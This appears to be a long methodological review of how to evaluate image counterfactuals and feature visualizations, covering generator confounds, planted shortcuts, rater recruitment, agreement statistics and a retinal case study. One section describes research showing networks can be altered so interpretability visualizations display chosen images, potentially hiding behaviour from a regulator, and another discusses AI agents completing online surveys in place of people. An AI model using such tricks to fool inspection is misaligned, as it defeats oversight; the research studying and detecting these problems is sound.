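A robust classifier is hard to flip with a faint pixel pattern, so the search has to change something more substantial. Väth and colleagues applied one diffusion-based method to several classifiers and measured how often the resulting images really belonged to the target class. Most flips were adversarial, except with the only robust classifier, where about 70% of the counterfactuals were judged to be in the target class.

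This doesn't help an engineer whose deployed classifier isn't robust. Counterfactuals for a robust replacement may be clear and faithful to the replacement, but they don't explain the deployed classifier. That classifier might use a fine texture that robust training would have taught it to ignore, and relying on it could be the flaw the engineer needs to find.

Zaher and colleagues aim to explain ordinary classifiers, and use robust networks only to measure distance, much as R-FID does for scoring. Their method builds a path of generated images from the original to a real example of the target class, and makes the path as smooth as possible in a robust network's features. It then moves the end of the path back towards the original, while the classifier under study still gives the end image the target label.

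Zaher and colleagues call the starting example critical, probably because of how the formula measures distance. A faint adversarial change hardly affects robust features, so the distance measure alone would strongly favor using one to flip the classifier. Starting from a real image of the target class keeps the search away from such solutions, but parts of that image that have nothing to do with the decision may also remain in the counterfactual.

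SCE's smoothed imitation of the classifier carries a similar risk of explaining the wrong model. The search stops only when the original classifier's prediction flips, which confirms that the image works on the deployed model but not that both models respond to it for the same reason. If the imitation leads the search to replace an entire smile, almost any smile classifier will change its prediction. Evaluators could examine real photographs on which the two models disagree and compare explanations made with and without the robust or smoothed model, as a later section does for retinal images.

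### Networks altered to show any picture

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) showed in *Don't trust your eyes* that someone with access to a network can choose what its feature visualizations look like. They studied visualizations made by optimizing pixels without a generator.

In one example, they wanted a unit that responds to feathers in photographs but whose visualization shows a donut. They trained a small detector to tell photographs from visualizations, including the noisy images at the start of the optimization. For a photograph, the detector blocks the signal from the network's donut unit and passes on the signal from the feather unit. For a visualization, it does the opposite, so the optimization produces a donut. After they did this to every unit in the last layer of Inception-V1, the network's ImageNet accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

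Another version needs no detector. It adds filters that are inactive on every natural image but activate when a unit's response exceeds what photographs produce, as usually happens during optimization. With these filters, optimization produced nearly the same picture for all 512 units in one layer of a ResNet-50, without changing the network's accuracy.

A company could use such tricks to hide a model's behaviour from a regulator, although Geirhos and colleagues present them mainly as a proof of concept. Realism might offer some protection, because natural-looking visualizations would probably be harder for a detector to recognize, and the silent filters would stay inactive if the visualization excited the unit no more than photographs do. None of the studies discussed here tested whether a generator-based method can be fooled in this way.

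Geirhos and colleagues then asked whether unaltered networks also process visualizations differently from photographs. They took units in the last layer of Inception-V1, where each unit stands for a known class, and compared the activity that different images caused in every earlier layer. In effect, their score is

$$\frac{r_{\text{vis}} - r_{\text{diff}}}{r_{\text{same}} - r_{\text{diff}}}$$

where each $r$ is an average rank correlation between two patterns of activity. For cats, $r_{\text{vis}}$ compares cat visualizations with cat photographs, $r_{\text{same}}$ compares cat photographs with each other, and $r_{\text{diff}}$ compares cat photographs with photographs of other classes. A score of 1 means that the network processes the visualization like another photograph of a cat. Zero means that it's no more similar than a photograph of an airplane.

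The score was close to zero through the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that these visualizations don't explain how the network processes natural images. They accept that a good visualization may differ from photographs in the earliest layers, but they expect similarity in the middle layers, which respond to things like object parts.

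They call the check necessary but not sufficient. A generator's photorealistic cat should activate the network much as other cats do, whether the unit responds to the whole cat or the generator added most of it. Generator-based methods could therefore pass the check easily without being more faithful.

The paper also proves that seeing the images a unit responds to most and least doesn't guarantee correct predictions about its responses to other images, unless one already knows a lot about the unit. Two units can share both extremes and respond differently to all other images. The proof only rules out a guarantee, so it's consistent with the experiments described earlier, in which people predicted above chance. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using visualizations to form hypotheses rather than confirm them, and using real images alongside the visualizations, though they note that explanations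 based on real images can be manipulated too.

### Changing the classifier or the generator

One direct way to test what the generator contributes is to change only the classifier, keeping the original image and the random noise fixed. If two classifiers rely on different features but their counterfactuals look the same, the images mostly reflect the generator.

The comparison by Väth and colleagues is a test of this kind. They included a random classifier and hypothesized that its counterfactuals would contain no meaningful changes. This control is useful to copy because a random classifier has learned nothing about beards or lesions, so any that appear must come from something other than the classifier.

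Zhou and colleagues used the same generator to visualize 100 single neurons and 100 learned features of one network. The language model GPT-5.4 rated how clearly each set of images shared a concept. Features averaged 2.90 out of 4 and neurons averaged 2.24. The researchers set a threshold of 2.5, which 74% of features and 28% of neurons passed. The generator evidently didn't make everything look equally meaningful. But GPT-5.4 was the only rater, and it rated how clear the shared concept was without checking whether it was correct.

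They also tried the reverse, replacing a generator trained on ImageNet with one trained only on faces. An automated quality score, QualiCLIP, fell from 0.579 to 0.479, which they take as evidence that a narrow generator can distort explanations. More worryingly, the face-trained generator still scored higher than MACO (0.423) and a method guided by text prompts (0.326), even though it was visualizing 100 randomly chosen features of a network trained on all kinds of images. A good quality score therefore doesn't show that the content came from the network.

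### Running the generator without guidance

Zhou and colleagues generated 2,000 images without guidance and compared them with images guided towards one feature. Two unguided sets differed by a KID of 0.32. The KID between guided and unguided images rose from 29.7 to 64.7 as the average activation rose from 6.2 to 16.2. The guidance clearly changed the images, but we can't tell from the score which changes are due to the feature.

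We can learn more by looking at images in order of activation. In another example, images with low activation showed green surfaces and lines like those of a tennis court, and a tennis ball appeared at higher activation. A viewer who saw only the strongest images might have missed that the feature also responds to the court.

For counterfactuals, an evaluator could run the original image through the same steps with the classifier's guidance switched off. If the skin becomes smoother in both versions, the generator caused the smoothing. The evaluator should also count how often the unguided version flips the classifier's prediction. If that happens for 15% of images, the guidance accounts for only part of an 80% flip rate in the guided version.

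This control can't reveal content that the generator adds only because guidance has produced something else. An unguided generator may draw few branches overall but add one whenever it draws a beak, so guidance that produces a beak would also produce a branch. To test whether the branch matters to the unit, the evaluator could paint it out and measure the unit's response again. If the response stays the same, the branch wasn't contributing. Both controls are proposals, and none of the studies in this section reports results for them.

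### Planting a shortcut

The strongest test starts from a classifier whose flaw the evaluator already knows. Bender and colleagues built three datasets for this. In the first, a mark like a copyright tag in the corner of a portrait correlates with smiling. The second contains grey squares whose brightness correlates with that of the background, so the classifier learns to use the background. In the third, all the malignant tissue comes from one hospital and all the benign tissue from another.

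They then measured whether the counterfactuals helped to repair the classifier. A simulated user who knew the true features inspected the images and proposed corrections to the training data. The researchers retrained the classifier with these corrections and tested it on data without the planted correlation. The gain is the share of errors that retraining removed, so a rise in accuracy from 80% to 90% is a gain of 50%.

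| Method | Faces with a tag | Grey squares | Tissue from two hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | 37.8% | 0.0% | 7.0% |
| DiME | 3.0% | 9.3% | −3.8% |
| FastDiME | 8.3% | −3.3% | 16.3% |
| SCE | 69.6% | 93.4% | 22.0% |

These results are more convincing than the non-adversarial rates because they depend on whether the explanation helped fix a real flaw. SCE's results were weaker when the researchers replaced the ResNet-18 with a vision transformer, with a gain of 30.9% on the faces with a tag. The simulated user is also better informed than a real user, so the experiment doesn't show that people would notice the shortcut.

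Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, looked for natural shortcuts in a classifier that separates freight cars from passenger cars. Their method edits one learned feature at a time and ranks the features by how many edits flip the real classifier's prediction. Graffiti, a shortcut that other researchers had already reported, ranked near the top, as did a view down a receding railway track, which was new. Correcting for the track raised average accuracy across combinations of car type and track from 96.4% to 97.2%. Finding the graffiti again is a useful check on the method, and the improvement after the correction suggests that the track mattered too.

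An explanation method that uses generated images can reveal a planted shortcut only if the generator can draw it. A generator trained on images without copyright tags, for example, may be unable to add one, and the method will then miss that shortcut however strongly the classifier relies on it. Evaluators should therefore check that the generator can reproduce the tag and that the classifier's answers change when someone adds or removes it by hand.

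An even better design would use two classifiers with the same generator. One would be trained on portraits in which the tag correlates with smiling, and the other on portraits in which the tag appears at random. A faithful method should change the tag for the first classifier and leave it unchanged for the second. Viewers could then look at counterfactuals for one classifier, without knowing which, and judge whether it uses the tag.

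## Choosing images, recruiting raters and analysing the answers

The choice of images can decide the result of a human study. If a team shows raters its best 20 counterfactuals out of 500, the images will probably look realistic, but the ratings won't show what the method usually produces.

### Hand-picked images and missing failures

*Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images*, which randomly varied display times, also measured the effect of hand-picking images. The researchers generated over 3,000 images and kept 450 that didn't look artificial at first glance. Later, they reused the text prompts for 39 of the 450, generating at least 11 new images per prompt without any selection. The hand-picked images looked more real to people than 84% of the new ones.

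The researchers also dropped every image that people had classified correctly more than 90% of the time, which removed 68 generated images but only 4 photographs. This was reasonable for a study of ambiguous cases, but it lowered the reported accuracy on generated images from at least 78% to 76%. In a test of explanations, the obvious fakes are the failures an evaluator most needs to know about.

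Researchers can also filter out a method's failures before the study starts. In *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, the method found a valid counterfactual for only 991 of 2,108 cases (47%), and participants saw only valid ones. As with realism scores, a comparison of two methods should therefore report how often each one fails and include a test on only the originals that both flipped.

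That study sampled its successes in a way worth copying. The researchers grouped explanations with similar metric scores, then drew at random from each group in proportion to its size. An evaluator of images could group them by original and target class, and should draw the sample before looking at them.

### Matching the real images

Suppose a method turns smiling faces into serious ones, and the evaluator mixes the results with the smiling originals. A rater who notices that the serious faces are the generated ones can get every answer right without seeing any defects. The real images should instead be photographs of other people with serious faces.

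Cropping, resolution and the faint blocky traces of compression can also reveal which images are generated. The evaluator should crop, resize and save the photographs and the generated images in the same way, but should not run the photographs through the generator. If the generator smooths skin, it would smooth the photographs too, and raters could no longer use that defect to tell the two sets apart.

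To check whether the real and generated images are well matched, the evaluator can train a simple classifier on only their file size, brightness and sharpness. If it separates real from generated images well above chance on images not used in training, raters may be able to use the same cues. It also helps to ask raters how they recognised an image as generated.

Familiar images cause a different problem. In the experiment with hand-picked images, participants could tick a box if they had seen an image before, and the image they ticked most often was a real portrait of Martin Luther King Jr. With counterfactuals, raters can become familiar with a face during the study itself, and someone who has seen the original may be able to tell that the other version was edited. Unless the task is to compare the two, each rater should see only one version of each face, with half the raters seeing the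 original and half the edited version.

### Experts, lay people and authors

Raters should resemble the people who will use the explanation, and they must be able to recognize the defects that matter. Anyone can judge a beard, but it may take a radiologist to notice the outline of a half-removed lesion. Expertise in neural networks is less obviously useful, since it didn't help people predict what activates a channel in GoogLeNet.

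Even experts may find generated images hard to detect. In *Evaluating clinical diversity and plausibility of synthetic capsule endoscopic images*, Vats, Pedersen and colleagues (2023) asked eight gastroenterology experts to tell real images of the gut, taken by a camera inside a capsule that patients swallow, from images generated by a GAN. An expert with 28 years of experience was right 51% of the time, and one with 36 years was right 58%.

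Authors make poor raters because they know their method's typical defects and have an interest in the result. Vats and colleagues thank eight doctors for their involvement, and their study had eight raters. One of these doctors is also an author and made suggestions about the experiments' design. The paper should state whether he was a rater, but it doesn't. Authors can still take the test as a separate benchmark, as the two lead researchers did in the covered-square experiment.

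### Practice, catch trials and learning

Colin and colleagues set their screening requirements in advance. Participants had to pass at least four of six practice trials, answer all four catch trials correctly, and finish within three standard deviations of the average time. About 440 people took part, and 377 met the requirements.

Their tasks involved clicking and writing, so the same rules would work differently in a test with two possible answers. Someone answering at random would pass at least four of six practice trials 34% of the time, but all four catch trials only 6% of the time. The catch trials would therefore screen out more people who guess, but they would also exclude some attentive people. Someone who gets each catch trial right 95% of the time would still fail at least one 19% of the time.

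Excluding raters who fail the practice trials can also distort the result if those trials are as difficult as the real ones, because these raters may be paying attention but unable to see the difference. Leaving them out makes the images look easier to detect than they are. The evaluator should report the number of exclusions for each method and the result with everyone included.

Participants' answers also change during a session. In the experiment with hand-picked images, people called 63% of images fake at the start, but this bias shrank after a few images. A short, unscored practice round should remove most of it.

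Raters can keep getting better at spotting fakes during a study. About five minutes of examples and feedback improved people's detection of StyleGAN3 faces, so a study that gives feedback throughout partly measures the effect of that feedback. Even without feedback, if every rater sees method A's images first, they will have more experience by the time they see method B's, which will probably fool them less often. Each rater should therefore see the images in a different random order, and a plot of accuracy against trial number will show how much they learned.

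### Participants who let AI answer

Participants in online studies can now have a language model complete a study for them. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) calls this "LLM pollution" and describes a study in which an alarming share of answers seemed to come from bots. The study recruited its participants through Prolific, a website that finds people for paid research.

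Suspected use of AI to write survey answers varies greatly between recruitment websites. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) surveyed 250 people about drones and privacy in July and August 2025, looking for signs of AI use such as pasted text and unusual answers to attention checks. The share of participants they suspected of using AI for written answers ranged from under 10% on Prolific to over 80% on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, though they could not confirm these suspicions. When they asked 50 people on Prolific not to use AI, they suspected none of them of using it. Blocking copy and paste on Mechanical Turk, however, made the data worse.

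None of those participants used an AI agent that completes a whole survey by itself in a web browser, but such agents have since become cheap and easy to run. *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate* (Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues, 2026) tested nine of them on a survey with many hidden checks. Every agent failed at least one check, but no single check reliably caught all nine. Written answers were the best way to tell the agents from people. The paper also cites estimates that such agents are still rare on most recruitment websites.

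These studies covered surveys, not judgements of images, so we don't know how often people use AI in a real-or-fake test. Using it could lower or raise the measured accuracy. If people are right 70% of the time on their own, accuracy drops to 68% when 10% of participants use a tool that does no better than chance. It drops to 54% when 80% use one, which makes the images look nearly perfect. A tool that detects faint pixel patterns would raise accuracy and make the images look worse than they do to people.

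An image study should include a few questions that require a written answer, such as what looked wrong, because a click on "real" or "fake" reveals little about whether a person or an AI answered. Xu and Malkin cite evidence that AI-written answers vary less than people's, so in a study based entirely on descriptions, a few of them could also make participants seem to agree more than they do about what a feature shows.

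### How much raters agree

Researchers often report Krippendorff's alpha to show how far raters agree:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

For yes-or-no answers, $D_o$ is the share of pairs of answers to the same image that differ. $D_e$ is the share that would be expected to differ if all the answers were shuffled among the images. Alpha is 1 when raters agree perfectly, 0 when they agree as often as expected by chance, and negative when they agree less often than that.

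The eight endoscopy experts had an alpha of 0.173 on the 50 images they all saw. If about half their answers were "real", $D_e$ was about 0.5 and $D_o$ about 0.41. Two experts would then give the same answer 59% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

Alpha also depends on how often raters choose each answer. If raters call 90% of images real, two of them will agree 82% of the time by chance. Actual agreement of 85% then gives an alpha of only 0.17.

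A low alpha can be a good sign in a realism test, because raters have no visible difference to agree on if the generated images look like photographs. Raters can also agree closely and still often be wrong. Two endoscopy experts from the same hospital had an alpha of 0.83 but identified only 57% and 55% of images correctly. They probably judged the images by similar signs, most of which had little to do with whether an image was real. An evaluator should therefore recruit experts from several hospitals.

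For ratings on a scale, researchers often use the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between images. If $\sigma_I^2$ is the variance between images, $\sigma_R^2$ the variance between strict and generous raters, and $\sigma_E^2$ everything else, the values for one rater and for the average of $k$ raters are

$$\mathrm{ICC}_1 = \frac{\sigma_I^2}{\sigma_I^2+\sigma_R^2+\sigma_E^2} \qquad \mathrm{ICC}_k = \frac{\sigma_I^2}{\sigma_I^2+(\sigma_R^2+\sigma_E^2)/k}$$

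The second formula shows why raters can disagree individually and still produce a usable average. Averaging over $k$ raters divides the rater variance and the remaining noise by $k$, but keeps the differences between images. For yes-or-no answers, alpha is close to the single-rater ICC, so the experts' alpha of 0.173 corresponds to a reliability of about 0.63 for the average of all eight. We would expect roughly the same correlation between their averages and those of eight similar experts. A reliability of 0.8 would take about 20 experts.

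Averaging doesn't remove mistakes that raters share. All eight experts mistook the same generated image for a real one and the same real image for a generated one. An average can also hide two groups with opposite views, so it's worth plotting the individual answers.

The study of tabular counterfactuals gives no values for either kind of ICC, but describes agreement between individuals as low and the reliability of the averages as higher but still modest. This affects the study's main result, because unreliable ratings weaken every correlation with them. If the averages had a reliability of 0.6, even a metric that tracked the true quality perfectly would correlate with them at only 0.77 ($\sqrt{0.6}$). The 0.88 that the study reports is Cronbach's alpha, which measures agreement among the five rating scales rather than among the raters.

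### Showing the same image twice

Raters may disagree because they hold different opinions or because they answer inconsistently. To separate the two, the evaluator has to show each rater some images twice.

In *Synthetic Skull CT Generation with Generative Adversarial Networks*, Naftchi-Ardebili, Singh and colleagues (2023) showed four radiologists 25 real and 25 generated pieces of skull scans each. These included six pairs of identical images, and the radiologists couldn't go back to earlier answers. On average, they changed their answer on 25% of the repeats.

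Suppose each radiologist has a settled opinion of every image but gives the opposite answer with probability $q$. The chance that a radiologist answers differently when shown an image again is $2q(1-q)$, which is 25% when $q$ is about 15%. Two radiologists with identical opinions would also disagree on 25% of images. If half their answers were "real", their alpha would be only 0.5. Without the repeats, an evaluator might attribute such a low alpha to a difference of opinion.

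The 25% figure is rough because it comes from only 6 changes in 24 pairs, and one radiologist made three of those changes. The true rate could plausibly be between 10% and 47%. Raters may also remember an image and repeat their first answer, which would make them look more consistent than they are. Spacing the repeats far apart reduces this risk. Only the first answer to each image should count towards accuracy.

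### Answers from one rater are not independent

Ten raters each complete 40 trials in which they look for the generated image among three, and they are right 36% of the time. Guessing would give 33%. If all 400 answers were independent, the 95% margin of error would be

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.36 \times 0.64}{400}} = 0.047$$

or 4.7 percentage points. But some raters are better than others, so a person's answers tend to resemble each other. The within-rater correlation $\rho$ measures how strongly. With $m$ answers from each rater, $n$ answers in total are worth only

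$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. A $\rho$ of 0.05 sounds negligible, but it means that raters' true success rates have a standard deviation of about 11 points. The 400 answers are then worth $400/2.95 \approx 136$, and the margin grows to 8.1 points. With only ten raters, a t-distribution is more appropriate and gives about 9.3.

Doubling the number of raters would reduce the 8.1 points to 5.7, while doubling the number of answers from each rater would reduce them only to 7.4. Ten raters can't provide more information than 200 independent answers would ($10/0.05$), however many trials they complete.

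The correlation can be much larger. In another task from Vats and colleagues, six experts ranked 37 sets of two real and two generated images by realism. They put a generated image first 63.5% of the time. If the 222 answers are treated as independent, the 95% interval runs from 57% to 70%, above the 50% expected by chance. But the six experts' rates ranged from 30% to 81%, which corresponds to a $\rho$ of about 0.13. With one rate per expert, the interval runs from 43% to 84%, so the result could easily be due to chance.

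The same correction affects the elimination shortcut that Colin and colleagues found. Each participant gave 40 answers, but the researchers' test treated the answers as independent. If $\rho$ were above about 0.04, the above-chance score on ViT-B/32 would no longer be significant. The score on ResNet-50 would remain significant even at $\rho = 0.05$, so the evidence for the shortcut is much stronger for ResNet-50.

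The simplest remedy is to calculate one rate per rater and analyse those rates. For the skull scans, the four radiologists' accuracies were 58%, 66%, 58% and 58%. Their average is significantly above 50% (p = 0.015), even with only four data points. Naftchi-Ardebili and colleagues nevertheless call the generated images indistinguishable from real ones.

Woodland and colleagues also compared rates for each of their sixteen GANs, but they seem to have compared the wrong ones. For one GAN, the five specialists judged 66% of real liver scans and 20% of generated ones to be real, yet the paper reports no significant difference (p = 0.424). With five people, a 46-point gap can't produce a p-value much above 0.2. The reported p-values instead follow the difference between the two error rates, which for this GAN were 34% on real scans and 20% on generated ones. If the researchers compared error rates,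 they tested whether participants leaned towards one answer, not whether they could tell the images apart.

### Random effects, and why more images help

A rate per rater takes no account of differences between images. If all the raters judge the same 20 images, and three of those happen to be unusually bad, recruiting more raters won't correct the result. A mixed-effects model allows for both kinds of variation:

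$$\log\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}} = \beta + u_j + v_i$$

Here $p_{ij}$ is the probability that rater $j$ is right about image $i$, and $\beta$ sets the level for a typical rater and image. The random effects $u_j$ and $v_i$ are higher for more perceptive raters and easier images, respectively. The model treats both as random draws from larger populations, so its margin of error applies to new raters and new images. To compare methods, the evaluator adds a term for the method and, if there is enough data, lets its effect vary between raters. With only four or five raters, the model can't estimate well how much raters differ, and the evaluator should interpret its margins of error cautiously.

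A simpler formula is enough for planning. If each rater gives $m$ answers and each image gets $k$ answers, the variance of the overall percentage is larger than it would be for independent answers by a factor of

$$1 + (m-1)\rho_R + (k-1)\rho_I$$

where $\rho_R$ is the correlation between answers from the same rater and $\rho_I$ the correlation between answers to the same image. The second correlation measures agreement between raters, so an alpha of 0.173 implies a $\rho_I$ of a little under 0.2.

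Leaving aside differences between raters, suppose an evaluator can collect 400 answers and $\rho_I$ is 0.2. If the answers cover 20 images, with 20 answers each, they give about as much precision as 83 independent answers. If they cover 200 images, with two answers each, they give about as much as 333. Using more images also makes rare defects more likely to appear. If 5% of a method's images have a severe defect, a random sample of 20 will contain none 36% of the time. But to identify which images are bad, the evaluator needs several answers per image, perhaps collected in a second round for those that someone rejected.

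Colin and colleagues found a similar pattern in a pilot study with 80 units from DINOv2. They repeatedly recalculated the network's score from random subsets of the data. With one image per unit and one answer per image, the score had a standard deviation of 0.038. Three answers about the same image reduced it to 0.028, whereas three fully independent answers would have reduced it to 0.022. One answer on each of ten images reduced it to 0.008, though this required more answers in total.

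They also found that 60 units were enough to match the score for all 80 to within about 0.006, and concluded that a study should cover more units instead of testing each one more thoroughly. That is good advice, but the 0.006 is too optimistic because the 60 units came from the same 80 they were compared with. The uncertainty about the network's other units is roughly twice as large.

### Planning the number of raters

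An evaluator can multiply the number of independent answers the test needs by the factor above. For example, an equivalence test on pairs with a margin of 0.5 in d′ needs about 110 independent answers. With 20 answers per rater, two answers per pair of images, a $\rho_R$ of 0.05 and a $\rho_I$ of 0.2, the factor is 2.15, so the study needs about 237 answers, or 12 raters. If screening removes as many people as it did for Colin and colleagues, the evaluator should recruit 14.

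If $\rho_R$ is 0.13, as in the endoscopy ranking task, the number before exclusions rises to 21. A small pilot study is useful mainly for estimating these correlations. If every rater saw the same 20 pairs, no number of raters would be enough, because 20 pairs can't be worth more than 100 independent answers ($20/0.2$).

### What to report

- How many images the method produced, how many failed, and how the researchers chose the ones they showed
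- Where the real images came from, and how their class, crop, resolution and file format match the generated ones
- Who the raters were, how the researchers recruited them, and whether any were authors
- The exact question, the examples and feedback, and the order of the images
- The exclusion rules, when the researchers set them, how many people they removed for each method, and the result without exclusions
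- Any checks for AI-assisted answers
- The numbers of raters and images, and of answers per rater and per image
- The name and value of the agreement measure, and how often raters changed their answer on repeated images
- The main result with a margin of error that allows for differences between raters and between images
- The individual answers, labelled by rater and image, so that others can repeat the analysis

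## A worked case: retinal counterfactuals judged by ophthalmologists

In *Development and validation of an AI algorithm to generate realistic and meaningful counterfactuals* (PLOS Digital Health, May 2025), Ilanchezian, Boreiko and colleagues gave experts a realism test and a blind grading test. The study's main images are fundus photographs, which show the back of the eye.

The classifier tests for diabetic retinopathy (DR), in which diabetes damages the blood vessels of the retina and leaves small haemorrhages and deposits. It has two output classes, DR for moderate or worse disease and healthy for everything else, including mild disease. This threshold affects how to read several of the results.

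### How the method makes an image

Three networks contribute to each image: a diffusion model trained on retinal photographs without their labels, an ordinary ("plain") classifier and a robust classifier. The plain classifier is more accurate than the robust one, at 92.4% against 90.0%, or 80.7% against 74.4% when healthy and diseased photographs count equally.

The method adds noise to a patient's photograph, stops halfway through the usual number of steps, and has the diffusion model remove the noise again. At each step, the diffusion model predicts a slightly cleaner image $\mu$, and the method shifts this prediction before going on. The study's preprint, *Generating Realistic Counterfactuals for Retinal Fundus and OCT Images using Diffusion Models* (Ilanchezian, Boreiko and colleagues, 2023), gives the shifted image as

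$$\mu' = \mu + \Sigma\,\lVert\mu\rVert_2\left(\lambda_c\,\hat{g} - \lambda_d\,\hat{h}\right)$$

Here $\Sigma$ is the variance the diffusion model predicts for that step, $\hat{g}$ is the direction that should raise the classifier's confidence in the target label, and $\hat{h}$ is the direction that leads away from the original photograph. Both directions have length 1, so the weights $\lambda_c$ and $\lambda_d$ control the balance between changing the label and preserving the appearance of the patient's eye.

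The direction $\hat{g}$ comes from both classifiers. Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, developed this approach for everyday photographs, because a plain classifier's gradient on its own produced hardly any visible change. They define a cone of 30° around the plain gradient. If the robust gradient lies inside the cone, the method follows it unchanged. If it lies outside, the method follows the nearest edge of the cone:

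$$\hat{g} = \cos 30^\circ\,\hat{g}_{\text{plain}} + \sin 30^\circ\,\hat{g}_{\perp} \approx 0.87\,\hat{g}_{\text{plain}} + 0.5\,\hat{g}_{\perp}$$

where $\hat{g}_{\perp}$ is the part of the robust gradient at right angles to the plain one, scaled to length 1. With so many pixels, the two gradients are probably more than 30° apart most of the time. The robust classifier then supplies a sizeable part of every step.

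For comparison, the researchers used an older method from *Sparse Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Image Space* (Boreiko, Augustin and colleagues, 2022). It changes the pixels directly, without a diffusion model, to make a robust classifier as confident as possible in the target label while keeping the change within a fixed limit. On fundus photographs, it had previously hidden lesions under artificial-looking blood vessels, and in the new study it also drew waves around them.

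The diffusion method also has a trade-off, between removing lesions and preserving the vessel pattern. With $\lambda_d$ at 0.7, 27% of the diseased photographs kept their DR label after editing, compared with 6% at 0.3. At 0.2, the method removed lesions more completely but redrew much of the vessel pattern. Ilanchezian and colleagues chose 0.5, which left 14% of diseased and 1.4% of healthy photographs with their original label. They describe choosing a value between 0.3 and 0.5 as a qualitative judgement.

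### Finding the generated photograph

Six ophthalmologists and four AI researchers who work on eye images each completed 80 trials. Each trial showed two real photographs and one counterfactual of the same class for up to 20 seconds, and the rater had to pick the generated one. Forty counterfactuals came from the diffusion method and 40 from the sparse method, with 20 in each set meant to look healthy and 20 diseased.

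| Counterfactuals | Raters | Found |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion | All ten | 36.3% |
| Sparse | Ophthalmologists | 90.4% |
| Sparse | AI researchers | 80.6% |
| Guessing | – | 33.3% |

The 95% interval for the diffusion images runs from 31.7% to 41.1%. The sparse images serve as catch trials, which the raters clearly passed. The diffusion method is much better than the sparse one, and no reasonable statistical correction would change that.

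The evidence is weaker for the article's stronger claim, that the diffusion images were "indistinguishable from real images". The interval treats the 400 answers as independent, although they came from ten people looking at 40 images. With the correlations assumed in the earlier planning example (0.05 within raters and 0.2 within images), the interval would run from about 26% to 47%. Even the published upper end of 41.1% is compatible with a d′ of about 0.3 if raters knew what to look for, and nearly 1 if they could only look for the odd one out. The researchers also set no margin in advance for an equivalence test.

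Viewing conditions probably made the task harder than it would be in real use. Twenty seconds for three images left less than seven seconds for each. The photographs were also 224 pixels wide, much smaller than those from a clinical fundus camera, so the result doesn't show that full-size counterfactuals would pass.

Two of the four AI researchers among the ten raters were the study's senior authors, and a third author, one of the seven ophthalmologists who took part in the project, may also have been a rater. This may matter less than it sounds, because the article reports that ophthalmologists at every level of experience were close to chance on the diffusion images and that AI researchers performed similarly. Still, the article should have given the result without those authors' ratings.

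The researchers began with 200 photographs and removed those the classifier got wrong, along with counterfactuals that did not change its prediction. They drew the test images at random from the rest, which avoids hand-picking. But the result covers only successful explanations of correct predictions, and someone auditing a classifier often needs to explain its errors.

### Why healthy counterfactuals were easier to spot

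Raters correctly identified counterfactuals as generated more often when the images were meant to look healthy than when they were meant to look diseased (odds ratio 1.82, p = 0.0005). Ilanchezian and colleagues suggest this happens because the diffusion model smooths the photograph while removing lesions and sometimes leaves traces of them.

The statistical model pooled the sparse and diffusion images, so the p-value doesn't test the diffusion images separately. If the same odds ratio applied to them, raters would have found about 43% of the healthy ones and 29% of the diseased ones. The healthy half would then have a visible defect that the overall figure of 36.3% doesn't show.

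The choice of real photographs is another possible explanation. The 160 real images included 40 with moderate disease, 20 with severe disease and 20 with proliferative disease, the most advanced stage. If the trials grouped mild disease with healthy eyes, as the classifier did, half of the real photographs in the diseased trials showed severe or proliferative disease. The method tends to produce small and medium-sized lesions, so a rater looking for the odd picture could easily have chosen a real photograph with large haemorrhages. This would make the diseased counterfactuals look better than they are.

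A lesion left in a counterfactual may accurately reflect the classifier's decision boundary, because this classifier's healthy class includes mild disease. The same lesion could also help a rater recognize the image as generated.

### The retinal scans

The researchers repeated the realism test with optical coherence tomography (OCT), which shows the layers of the retina in cross-section. The classifier labeled each scan as healthy or as showing one of three diseases: abnormal vessel growth, deposits called drusen, or swelling caused by diabetes. This time all 80 trials used the diffusion method.

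Ophthalmologists beat chance in every class and did best on counterfactuals meant to look healthy, identifying 66.7% of them. The method had filled cavities with normal-looking tissue without restoring the thickness of the layers, and some of the drusen were too regular. AI researchers had less than half the ophthalmologists' odds of answering correctly (odds ratio 0.44), so a study that tested only AI researchers would have overestimated the realism of these scans.

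Ilanchezian and colleagues think the scans were easier to detect partly because these diseases change large parts of the retina, whereas early DR leaves small, local lesions. They also note that most of the diseased scans in the collection show advanced disease. Both explanations are plausible, but the two tests also differed in design. In the scan test, raters saw images from the same method 80 times and said afterwards that they had quickly noticed its regularities. In the fundus test, they saw images from that method 40 times, mixed with sparse images whose lines and waves may have led them to look for the wrong defects.

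### Grading the disease

The preprint contained only the realism test. For the 2025 article, five ophthalmologists also graded 40 fundus images as healthy or as DR that needs referral, without being told which were real. Twenty were real and 20 were diffusion counterfactuals, and each group had ten images of each class. The researchers reasoned that if the edits were clinically meaningful, the ophthalmologists should grade the counterfactuals as well as they graded the real images.

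The ophthalmologists were right on 81% of the real photographs and 78% of the counterfactuals (p = 0.6). The odds ratio was 0.83, with a 95% interval from 0.41 to 1.65. With 81% as the baseline, those limits correspond to 64% and 88% accuracy on counterfactuals. The study therefore can't rule out a drop of 17 percentage points, which would matter a great deal to anyone relying on the images. The true interval is probably wider, since the analysis treats 200 answers from five people as independent. One of the five was an author, and she gave a fifth of the answers.

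The researchers argue that the comparison is, if anything, unfair to the counterfactuals, because three of the 20 real photographs showed severe or proliferative disease and were presumably easy. This is a good point, because if the ophthalmologists got all 15 answers about those three right, they got 66 of the other 85 right, or 78%, the same as for the counterfactuals.

The choice of counterfactuals has the opposite effect, and it is the most serious problem with this test. More than five participants in the realism test had already judged each of the 20 to be real. This filter would tend to remove images with a conspicuous leftover lesion, which are easier to recognize as generated and which an ophthalmologist is more likely to grade as diseased when they should look healthy. The filter wasn't very strict, since about 79% of images would pass if all ten raters guessed, but the 78% accuracy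 still describes the method's more convincing images rather than its usual output.

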